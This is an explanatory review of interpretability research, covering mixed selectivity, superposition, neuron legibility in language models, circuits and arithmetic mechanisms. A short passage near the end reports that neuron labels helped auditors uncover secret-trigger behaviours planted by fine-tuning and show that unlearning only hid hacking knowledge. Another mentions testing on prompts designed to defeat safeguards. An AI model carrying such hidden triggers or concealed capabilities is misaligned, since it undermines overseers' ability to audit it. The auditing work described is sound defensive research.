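| Cell | Neither | Sound only | Light only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 2 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Linear mixing | 2 | 12 | 6 | 16 |
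| Nonlinear mixing | 2 | 4 | 3 | 20 |

In linear mixing, each variable adds a fixed amount to the neuron's response. For example, a sound adds 10 spikes and a light adds 4, whether or not the other is present. In nonlinear mixing, the effect of one variable depends on the other. The sound might add 2 spikes without the light but 17 with it, so the responses to each alone are not enough to predict the response to both.

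Nonlinear mixtures let later neurons compute functions they otherwise couldn't. For example, a neuron that fires when a weighted sum of a and b exceeds a threshold can't compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. If the weights are v and w, the sums for the four possible inputs are 0, v, w and v + w. To compute XOR, v and w must both exceed the threshold, while 0 and v + w must not. This is impossible because v and w have the same total as 0 and v + w.

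Adding one unit that computes the product ab solves the problem:

XOR = a + b − 2ab

| a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A unit that mixes its inputs linearly, such as 3a + 2b, would not help, since it gives the later neuron only another weighted sum of a and b. An artificial network can compute the product with one ReLU neuron, because ReLU(a + b − 1) equals ab when both inputs are 0 or 1.

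Animals face the same problem when they learn which things go together. In an example from Miller and Fusi (2013), an animal sees picture A or B, then picture A′ or B′, and must respond only if the two belong together. Cells that each recognise one picture are not enough, but adding a cell that distinguishes A′ from B′ only after the animal has seen A makes the task solvable.

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, describe the general advantage of mixing in terms of dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent quantities available to a weighted sum of the cells' activity. If two variables have k values each, specialised cells provide at most 2k − 1 dimensions, counting a constant, while nonlinear mixing can provide k². With ten values each, that is 19 dimensions compared with 100. The number of ways a later neuron can sort the possible situations into two groups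 grows exponentially with dimensionality.

They also point out that training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40% of the cells that researchers sample in its prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and memory. If each cell could serve only one task, two or three tasks would use up the area's cells.

### Mixing and mistakes in monkeys

In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues looked for this advantage in recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys. The monkeys saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember the objects and their order. In some blocks of trials they then had to recognise the sequence, and in others to recall it by looking at the objects in the right order. With four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks, there were 24 conditions.

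Many of the neurons mixed these variables nonlinearly. One responded mostly when object A or D came second, but only in the recall task and only after object C.

The team then added noise to the data so that each neuron's average response was the same in both tasks, which meant that no neuron was selective for the task by the usual standard. A classifier using the whole population's activity could still identify which task the monkey was doing, because the differences between individual conditions remained. The same was true of the first and second objects. A tuning curve for any one of these variables would have missed this information.

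Rigotti and colleagues measured dimensionality by estimating how many of the 2²⁴ ways of sorting the 24 conditions into two groups a linear classifier could learn from the neurons' activity. They took the base-2 logarithm of that number, so the maximum was 24. The neurons reached this maximum while the monkeys held both objects in memory, whereas simulated specialised neurons with the same amount of noise provided fewer than 8 dimensions. The result for the real neurons is partly an extrapolation, because the team combined cells recorded at different times and created extra neurons by relabelling the objects in real recordings to study larger populations.

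In the recall task, which had 12 conditions, dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on errors. The monkeys had apparently not forgotten the two objects, since a classifier could identify both from the neurons' activity equally well on correct and error trials. The difference in dimensionality remained when the team removed the linear part of each neuron's response, but became negligible when they removed the nonlinear part.

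This links the monkeys' performance specifically to nonlinear mixing, but it doesn't show that losing the mixing caused the errors, because nobody disrupted the mixing to test this. Rigotti and colleagues note that signals unrelated to the task affect nonlinear mixtures more than they affect specialised responses. A distracted monkey might therefore have made mistakes for another reason and lost dimensionality as a side effect.

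Neurons that are easy to describe can also produce high dimensionality, as twenty-four cells would if each responded to a different condition. The team ruled this out for their recordings, where neurons typically responded to many conditions. Having one cell per condition also quickly requires many cells, since ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations.

If a circuit mixes its inputs through random connections, there is no particular reason why a given cell has one mixture and not another. According to *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making*, such mixtures can arise in networks with little circuit structure, in which case a single cell's responses reveal little about how the circuit is organised. The population could still have a simple job, such as deciding whether two pictures belong together, even if no one could identify a job for each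 cell.

### Whether brain cells come in types

In 2019, however, Junya Hirokawa and colleagues reported evidence for distinct types of cell. In *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* (2019), Onken, Xie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about an area involved in economic choices. They grouped neurons once by how similar their responses were and again by which variable each neuron encoded. If the neurons form categories, the two groupings should match.

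If cells come in types, one description can cover every cell of a type, as it can for InceptionV1's curve detectors. This would help even if each type responded to a mixture of features, as long as all cells of that type responded to the same mixture.

Distinct categories of neurons seem to be rare outside primary sensory areas. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* compared regions across the cortex and found categories in only a few, all primary sensory areas. Regions involved in cognition had higher-dimensional activity. But in every region, a linear classifier could separate the conditions almost as well as possible, so a region can have some structure among its neurons without losing much flexibility.

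Researchers also disagree about how common nonlinear mixing is. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* treats nonlinear mixing as the usual form and reports that linear mixing is marginal in recordings. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* found only limited nonlinear mixing in monkeys' prefrontal and parietal cortex, though more in the prefrontal. The choice of task may explain some of the disagreement. Fusi and colleagues point out that a task with few conditions can't produce high-dimensional activity, however many neurons researchers record.

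Mixing can also make it harder to learn from few examples. Suppose an animal has to judge which ear a sound is louder in after hearing only a few examples. Fusi and colleagues show that it will do better if its brain first reduces the signals from the two ears to one number, the difference between them, because this discards irrelevant variation. We should therefore expect readable, low-dimensional activity when one quantity determines the answer, and mixtures when the answer depends on many combinations of variables.

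Some conclusions about a circuit don't depend on whether each neuron has a single job. An earlier study of mice found that different layers of the orbitofrontal cortex represent different decision variables, but its analysis assumed that each neuron encodes just one. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* and found that the conclusions about the layers still held.

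### Whether selective units matter more

Even if most units respond to mixtures, the few specialised ones might do most of the work. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in three artificial image classifiers. They borrowed a measure of selectivity from neuroscience:

selectivity = (highest class average − average for other classes) / (highest class average + average for other classes)

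A unit with an average activation of 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The measure is 0 if a unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

Morcos and colleagues then set each unit's activation to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network that classifies small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. The early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective units were also no more important than unselective ones.

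Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that generalise well depend less on single units. They trained 200 networks of the same design on the same photographs. The five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, also made networks more robust to the removal of units, and it made their units less selective. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might harm performance, and warned that studies that concentrate on such units may be misleading.

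These results are weak evidence against single jobs, though they were a useful warning against looking for "cat neurons". A curve detector responds to curves in photographs of every class, so its class selectivity would be close to zero even though it has one easily described job. Removing it could also harm recognition of many classes, which may be why less selective units mattered more in the early layers. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. Removing one unit at a time can also understate the importance of any unit that has a backup.

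### The geometry of superposition

Superposition results from a shortage of dimensions, but neurons can be polysemantic without one, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose one neuron stores the sum of two features, x + y, and another stores their difference, x − y. Both neurons are polysemantic, but there are only two features in two dimensions. Adding the activations gives exactly 2x and subtracting them gives exactly 2y, so the features don't interfere.

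Interference becomes unavoidable when a third feature has to fit into the same two dimensions. In the simplest toy model that Elhage and colleagues studied, a network compresses a list of features, x, into a shorter list and then tries to reconstruct the original:

h = Wx, and then y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W gives each feature a direction, and b is a list of adjustable constants. To read a feature, the network measures how far h points in that feature's direction. Three directions in a plane are as far apart as possible when they are 120° from one another. Each active feature then changes the readings of the other two by cos 120°, or −0.5. If b is zero and active features have a value of 1, the results are:

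| Active features | Readings before the ReLU | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active alone, the ReLU removes the interference and the reconstruction is perfect. When two are active, each comes out at half its value, and when all three are active, they cancel out.

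The arrangement is more worthwhile when features are rarely active together. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, the share is 57%. The network could instead represent two features in perpendicular directions, but it would then lose the third every time it was active.

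Elhage and colleagues' trained models arranged features in regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions but still leaves some out. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), features interfere little when the network has to compress them slightly, but interfere substantially when it has to compress them a lot.

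A large model wouldn't need to accept interference as strong as −0.5, because a space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more directions than it has dimensions, even with every pair nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues doubted that the regular shapes would appear in real networks. They were more confident in their toy models' prediction that readable and polysemantic neurons can occur in the same layer, which researchers had already observed in real networks.

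### Telling the two kinds of mixing apart

A neuron that responds to two things could be an example of either mixed selectivity or superposition, and its tuning curves may look the same in both cases. The explanations differ in other ways:

| | Nonlinear mixed selectivity | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Later units need the combination | There are more features than dimensions |
| When it helps | The variables occur together, and the combination matters | The features rarely occur together |
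| Effect of adding neurons | The mixtures remain useful | Features should get more separate directions |
| What a reader needs to find | Which combinations the network uses | The direction of each feature |

Superposition is the more hopeful diagnosis for someone trying to interpret the network, because a sparse autoencoder might recover the separate features. With XOR, a researcher who kept only a and b would lose the product ab, which the calculation needs. The researcher could instead count "both a and b" as its own feature, and the neuron that computes ab would then have a single job. But the number of possible combinations grows so quickly with the number of features that this works only if the network relies on fairly few of them.

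An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by presenting both features at once. The mixture is part of the computation if later neurons use the joint response to compute something, and it is interference if the joint response only makes each feature harder to read. Such inputs may be rare in ordinary data, especially if superposition is correct, so researchers would often have to construct them.

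### Linsefors's case against superposition in neurons

The answer may also depend on which part of a network researchers examine. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. She limits this claim to models that are close to full capacity, because compression is unnecessary in a model with spare capacity.

One of her reasons is that the stream needs more compression. In GPT-2 small, for example, the stream has 768 dimensions for each token, but the 12 MLP blocks that write to it contain 36,864 neurons, or 48 for every dimension. The attention heads write to it too.

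Superposition everywhere would also cause interference. Linsefors thinks the extra storage would probably not be worth the work of correcting the resulting errors. In the example with three features, the ReLU corrected the errors without extra computation, but only when one feature was active at a time.

Her remaining reason is that VPD, a method from Goodfire that breaks a model's weights into components, found fewer working components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If a model has fewer mechanisms than neurons, the mechanisms don't have to share neurons. But VPD would undercount the mechanisms if it merged separate ones or missed ones that matter only on rare inputs, and rarely used features are the most likely to be in superposition.

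Arora, Wu and colleagues provide some independent support in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. If the neurons each mixed many features, the autoencoder features should have given a sparser description. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases, but superposition predicts this too, since features that share a neuron should rarely be active together.

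An obvious objection is that language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons. They could do this by using a combination of neurons for each fact, since 100 neurons have 161,700 possible combinations of three. Shone and Dunlap found that facts do depend on many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. A person could describe every neuron involved, but this may still be superposition by definition if each fact counts as a feature. It is not if only the related concepts count. This ambiguity is a good reason to share Linsefors's doubt that superposition is a very useful concept in practice.

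In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) disagree with her about neurons, which they say contribute to several features depending on the context. They agree that the residual stream is crowded, and explain why that would be a problem even if researchers had a perfect list of features. Researchers can calculate a "virtual weight" between two components by comparing the direction one writes to in the stream with the direction the other reads from. When directions overlap, unrelated components get virtual weights too. In the example with three features, the weights would show each feature inhibiting the others with a strength of −0.5, although the features are unrelated.

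Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic researchers had found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens, and suspected that these were interference. To study these weights in a simpler setting, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored its virtual weights by how much they affect the output and whether the effect helps. If researchers could identify interference weights reliably, they could delete them and read the algorithm from the rest. Until then, someone who has labelled every neuron correctly could still misread how the neurons work together.

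## How legible the neurons of large language models are

In two 2023 studies, very few neurons in language models seemed to have a function that a person could name. In one, GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and about 1.7% of them were interpretable by the project's most generous measure, according to Cammarata, who started the project. In the other, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

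Researchers knew of some readable neurons. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) examined a family of models with up to 66 billion parameters and found many neurons in the early layers that detect particular tokens or short runs of tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared copies of GPT-2 trained from different random initial weights. Between 1% and 5% of neurons had a counterpart in another copy that fired on the same inputs, and these usually had clear interpretations. But they were a small minority, and most researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. In January 2026, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues) still treated polysemantic neurons as widespread and proposed a team of AI agents to describe them.

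In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire and in Anthropic's Fellows programme reported that most neurons in modern language models are readable.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata begins his case with the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars. His team once thought it responded to two unrelated things, but he now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

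If he is right, the neuron detects one feature, and the team misread it because they were looking for objects rather than shapes. The network would still have to distinguish cats from cars, but it could use other neurons for that, such as ones that detect fur or wheels. Combining simple clues is ordinary computation that a person can follow.

The two interpretations predict different responses to new images. A plain V on a blank background should activate a V detector strongly, and a cat's face with the V removed should not. Cammarata's account must also explain the whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts that persuaded the team in 2020, since a neuron that responded only to Vs should not favor any of these.

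Even a conclusive answer would apply to only one neuron in an old image classifier. It would remove a famous reason for pessimism, but finding out how legible the neurons of language models are requires studying those models directly.

### What 90% of neuron poles means

Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

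A pole is one of the two signs that a neuron's activation can have. A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, but most recent language models use gated neurons, which can. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, g and u, and combines them:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero, so g works as a gate:

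| Gate, g | Other sum, u | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.3 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.3 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.7 |
| −2 | −3 | 0.7 |

A neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, and adds the result to the residual stream. A negative activation therefore pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction from a positive one. The Llama neuron that promotes the word "John" does so when its activation is negative, because its gate is open only then.

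Counting poles makes a model look cleaner than counting neurons would. A neuron whose positive pole responded to legal contracts and whose negative pole responded to recipes would count as two clean poles. If 90% of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have two clean poles, and many of those would have two different jobs. Counting poles is reasonable because the two poles have opposite effects, but it makes the audit's figure hard to compare with the 1.7% from 2023. The two figures also come from different models and tests. The 2023 project scored simulations, while the audit judged how many jobs each pole had.

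The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. Qwen3-32B has a neuron for Donald Trump that responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Each neuron appears to have one function if the auditor counts only the strongest activations, but counting the weak ones requires deciding whether steam engines belong with the *Titanic*. Cammarata thinks weak activations mostly add related things and seldom make a neuron unreadable.

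He found that some neurons appeared to have extra functions only because of faults in the auditing tool. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have several unrelated functions, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the text before the activation. This explanation is reasonable for that neuron, but an auditor who keeps looking for a connection whenever a neuron seems to have two functions, and stops when it seems to have one, will bias the estimate towards neurons having a single function.

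Cammarata puts little weight on the exact number, which he describes as a rough indication of what the network is like. He included it because early reviewers felt lost without one. In the small samples he has examined most closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles, so even his main estimate would leave 2–4% of them, or roughly 65,000 to 130,000, unexplained. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure with a separate labelling study.

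### Removing the weak activations

Ignoring a model's weak activations is justified if the model depends mainly on the strong ones. Tigges and colleagues tested whether Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, depends mainly on strong activations. Each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In each layer, the experts that receive a token have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss on ordinary text by 2.9%.

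A model with only slightly higher loss can be much worse. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) suggests measuring the damage by how much less computation a developer would need to train an equally bad model. Suppose that ten times as much training computation lowers a model's loss by 10%. A 2.9% rise in loss would then be like training with about half the computation. Nanda replied that the right conversion for a given model is usually hard to find, so this is only an illustration.

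By the same standard, sparse autoencoders do much worse. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of 2024 at a single layer usually made a language model perform only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tigges and colleagues, by contrast, removed activations from every layer at once. Neurons therefore compare well with autoencoders, although the two procedures changed different parts of different models.

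An average loss can also hide a model's most interesting abilities. *Dmitry's Koan* points out that tracking which words tend to follow the previous two or three could explain almost all of a language model's performance, as measured by loss. Researchers can therefore interpret a network only to a given level of precision. If a model needed its weak activations only for difficult reasoning, removing them might barely change its average loss on ordinary text.

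The result also depends on which neurons the researchers count. In addition to the experts its router chooses, the model has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. inneratom-ai calculated that, with the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When it ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

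The router may also account for some of the neatness. If an expert receives only tokens from computer code, its neurons will respond only to code, no matter how they would respond to a poem. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method and found that the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups, so sorting the inputs had produced much of the selectivity. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

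### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues also examined whether each neuron's strong activations have anything in common. Seemingly unrelated texts may involve the same calculation, so they looked at a neuron's connections as well as the texts that activate it. For each activation, they traced which earlier components caused it and which later ones used it, then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect on the model. One neuron responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

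Liu and colleagues also give a neuron several descriptions when one is not enough, so they disagree with Tigges and colleagues less than the two teams' conclusions suggest. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but they claim that a neuron's important activations have few functions and that a short text can describe them.

AI agents wrote these descriptions after experimenting on the neurons. In the detection test, one of several the team ran, a language model read a neuron's description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

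Random text is an easy test because it rarely contains the cases that would show that a description is too broad. Huang and colleagues found this weakness in the 2023 scores. For the Colorado neuron, passages about Denver, Salt Lake City and skiing in the Alps would be a much harder test.

Accuracy of 95% also means less for a neuron that seldom fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge will correctly identify 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires, but will wrongly predict that it fires in 4,995 others. Fewer than 2% of its predictions that the neuron fires will be right.

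The simulation test is more demanding because it depends on how strongly the neuron fires on each token and whether this affects the model's predictions. The team silenced a neuron, which makes those predictions worse, and measured how much of the damage they could undo by substituting activations that a judge had guessed from the neuron's description. The judge's guesses repaired 73% of the damage that perfect guesses would have repaired. If silencing a neuron did 100 units of damage and perfect guesses could repair 80, the judge's guesses would repair about 58. The 73% figure covers only strong activations, which the team found easiest to describe.

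In the last test, the agents used the descriptions to write new text that would activate the neurons. Their text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This would be unlikely if the descriptions only fit the examples they were based on, so the result is good evidence that they identify something the neurons respond to. It does not show that they identify everything the neurons respond to, since an agent could activate the Colorado neuron very strongly without knowing about tornadoes.

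All of these results depend on the text the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people want to understand models partly to anticipate dangerous behaviour in new situations, so explanations should be tested in such situations. It suggests testing them on nonsense text, strange tokens that make models behave erratically, developers' system prompts, and prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. It also suggests giving a model a sequence of observations from an invented environment and asking for the next one, so that the model has to work out the environment's rules from the prompt. A neuron's label might be accurate for news articles but useless for explaining how the model learns such a rule.

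testingthewaters adds a simple standard: an explanation should tell researchers more about what a model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt. Labels can easily fail this. If a prompt mentions Denver, it is no surprise that a Colorado neuron is active. The tools that failed in *Pando* had the same problem.

### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron can respond to several unrelated things and still have one consistent effect, because its output vector never changes. Shone and Dunlap therefore labelled neurons by what they contribute to the model's output. Earlier, *Decoding specialised feature neurons in LLMs with the final projection layer* (2025) had tried to translate neurons' weights directly into the words they make more likely. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) had also compared what each neuron reads with what it writes, in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from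 Their Input-Output Functionality*, and identified "enrichment neurons", which add to the model's representation of a concept as an early step in recalling facts.

A neuron's output can be more informative than its input. For example, an automated description of the texts that activate the "John" neuron did not mention the word that the neuron promotes.

Reading the output this way is harder for a neuron in an early layer, because later layers process its contribution before the model chooses a word. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer would affect the model's later processing and averages the estimate over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that some of these positions add a lot of noise to the average. Their improved lens discards most of the noisy positions and more reliably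 reveals the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning. A label from the original lens could therefore be wrong even if the neuron has a clear function.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Researchers had suspected that each layer encoded information differently, which would have required a separate dictionary for every layer. A shared encoding makes it much easier to follow information from one neuron to the next.

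But knowing what a vector means on its own may not be enough to predict its effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that made a language model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it. He also trained two vectors that each made the model do one task when he added them separately, but made it do an unrelated task when he added them together. These results show that the rest of a model can respond to a vector in complicated ways, but Hewitt designed the vectors to behave strangely, so they don't show that neurons' output vectors do the same. Thousands of neurons write to the residual stream for each token, so researchers need to test combinations of neurons as well as single ones.

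Neuron labels are already useful for some tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their labels and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector changed a model's behaviour about as well as methods that require training.

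They also compared each neuron before and after further training gave a model a hidden behaviour, such as responding to a secret trigger. The new behaviour reused functions that the neurons already had, which helped an auditor discover it. Developers had trained another set of models to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking, and the neurons helped show that most of the training methods had apparently hidden this knowledge without removing it. An auditor can make discoveries like these by finding a few relevant neurons, without working out the model's whole algorithm.

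### From labelled neurons to an algorithm

A label such as "Colorado" describes the result of a computation but not how the model carries it out. In the detection test, the judge could recognise a passage about Colorado because it was itself a trained language model. How Qwen recognises Colorado depends on the neurons and attention heads that feed the Colorado neuron, and on the parts that feed those. In Qwen3-32B, a single neuron has 10,240 weights for reading the residual stream and 5,120 for writing to it, and a label does not describe most of these 15,360 weights.

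Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, had taken a step from neurons to algorithms in November 2025. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct form over the incorrect one, and kept the highest-ranked as the circuit. They then ran two tests:

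- Faithfulness: replace every neuron outside the circuit with its average activation. The preference should survive, for a score of 1.
- Completeness: replace the neurons inside the circuit instead. The preference should disappear, for a score of 0.

Suppose the model normally scores "have" 4 points higher than "has", and scores them equally when every neuron is set to its average. If the difference is 3.8 points with the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. If the difference is 0.2 points with only the rest of the model, the completeness score is 0.2/4, or 0.05.

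About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons per token were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. Earlier studies had concluded that neurons gave much larger circuits than sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues found that those studies had measured the output of the MLP block, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of ranking neurons closed the remaining gap.

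The researchers also studied questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer. A person can follow this procedure of looking up the state and then its capital. It is a better example of a legible algorithm than any collection of labels because it includes the order of the steps and lets researchers predict what will happen when they change one.

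The account is still only an outline, because it does not explain how the model looks up a state, which may involve a separate stored association for each city. The verb circuit lists only neurons, so it leaves out the attention heads. In "The secretaries near the cars have", these heads have to carry the information that "secretaries" is plural past the word "cars". Arora and colleagues held each head's attention pattern fixed when they ranked the neurons, so their method does not explain why the heads attend to the right noun.

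A circuit of 200 neurons is possible because the question is so narrow. The tests measure only whether the model prefers "have" to "has", and ignore how it came to expect a verb at all. inneratom-ai's counts, by contrast, cover a model's whole prediction. They come from 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and use the same limit as Tigges and colleagues, a 2.9% rise in loss. The families of dense models, which have no separate experts, all showed an increase with size:

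| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons that each model needed fell as models got larger, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose. This makes larger models harder to explain, even though they are cleaner when measured by share. The number matters more to someone who wants to follow an algorithm, because they have to deal with every active neuron, however many others are silent.

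These counts probably overstate how many neurons an ideal explanation would need. inneratom-ai kept the neurons with the strongest activations, which are not always the ones that matter most to the prediction. Arora and colleagues' results show how much a better ranking can shrink a circuit. The limit is also stricter for larger models, because they start with a lower loss and a 2.9% rise allows them less additional error. Correcting for both problems would probably still leave too many of the 286,000 neurons for a person to follow, unless many of them can share one description.

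This helps explain how Cammarata can describe networks as already clean while Hilton puts researchers' understanding of the leading models below 0.01%. By a standard as strict as the one Hilton's colleagues at ARC applied to their 432-parameter network, labelling a neuron adds very little understanding until someone can also explain how its activity combines with the rest of the network. No one has published a calculation that would confirm or refute the 0.01% figure, which would be very different under another definition of understanding.

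Hilton also thinks that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary of the MIT Technology Review article. Potts said the essay does not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. The article appeared on 19 October, before Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap published their results, so these comments do not take those results into account. Cammarata told the magazine that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

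Researchers also lack an agreed way to decide which neurons belong together. CarolusRenniusVitellius suggests looking for parts that training selects together, so that they appear and disappear as a unit. If such groups exist and are few enough, an explanation could describe each group instead of each neuron. Tigges and colleagues' modes might help find these groups, because a mode already records which other components a neuron works with.

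The simulation test could be extended to check whether descriptions of single neurons together explain a model. Tigges and colleagues measured how well a description could stand in for one neuron while the rest of the model ran normally. Researchers could instead replace the activations of every neuron in a layer with ones guessed from descriptions, then do the same in several layers at once. Small errors in one layer would change the inputs to the next, as Bushnaq warned would happen with sparse autoencoders. If the model still worked, the descriptions would capture most of what its neurons do. If it failed even though each description worked well on its own, the missing information would be in the weak activations or in the exact strengths with which neurons act together.

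## Whether large models compute by algorithms or by many heuristics

Addition is a good task for studying how the parts of a language model work together, because researchers know the right answers and several methods for reaching them. Since 2024, different teams have analyzed how models do addition and described it as thousands of small rules, as rotation around circles, and as two estimates that run in parallel. If large models rely on loose rules even for addition, we should be less hopeful of finding short algorithms for tasks that have no known method.

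### Two ways to tell them apart

The column method of addition that children learn needs only a table of the 100 sums of two digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. A table of answers would need 10,000 entries for pairs of numbers below 100, and a million for pairs below 1,000. A set of heuristics falls between these extremes. Each heuristic, such as "two odd numbers have an even sum", applies to some problems and only narrows down the answer.

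Unusual inputs can distinguish an algorithm from a set of heuristics. The column method works as well on 40-digit numbers as on two-digit ones, while heuristics fail wherever no rule applies or the rules conflict.

A description of heuristics can also grow faster than a description of an algorithm as the inputs get larger. Suppose a model finds a sum by combining its last digit with a detector for its rough size, and each detector covers ten consecutive numbers. The model needs 20 detectors to add two numbers below 100, and ten times as many for each extra digit. The column method needs no new rules for longer numbers. The difference is still one of degree, since even the column method includes a small memorised table.

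### Thousands of small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on problems such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different problem to see how the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads carried the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where MLP blocks computed the answer. This circuit preserved 96% of the right answer's score, averaged over the four basic operations, which locates the calculation but doesn't explain how the MLP blocks do it.

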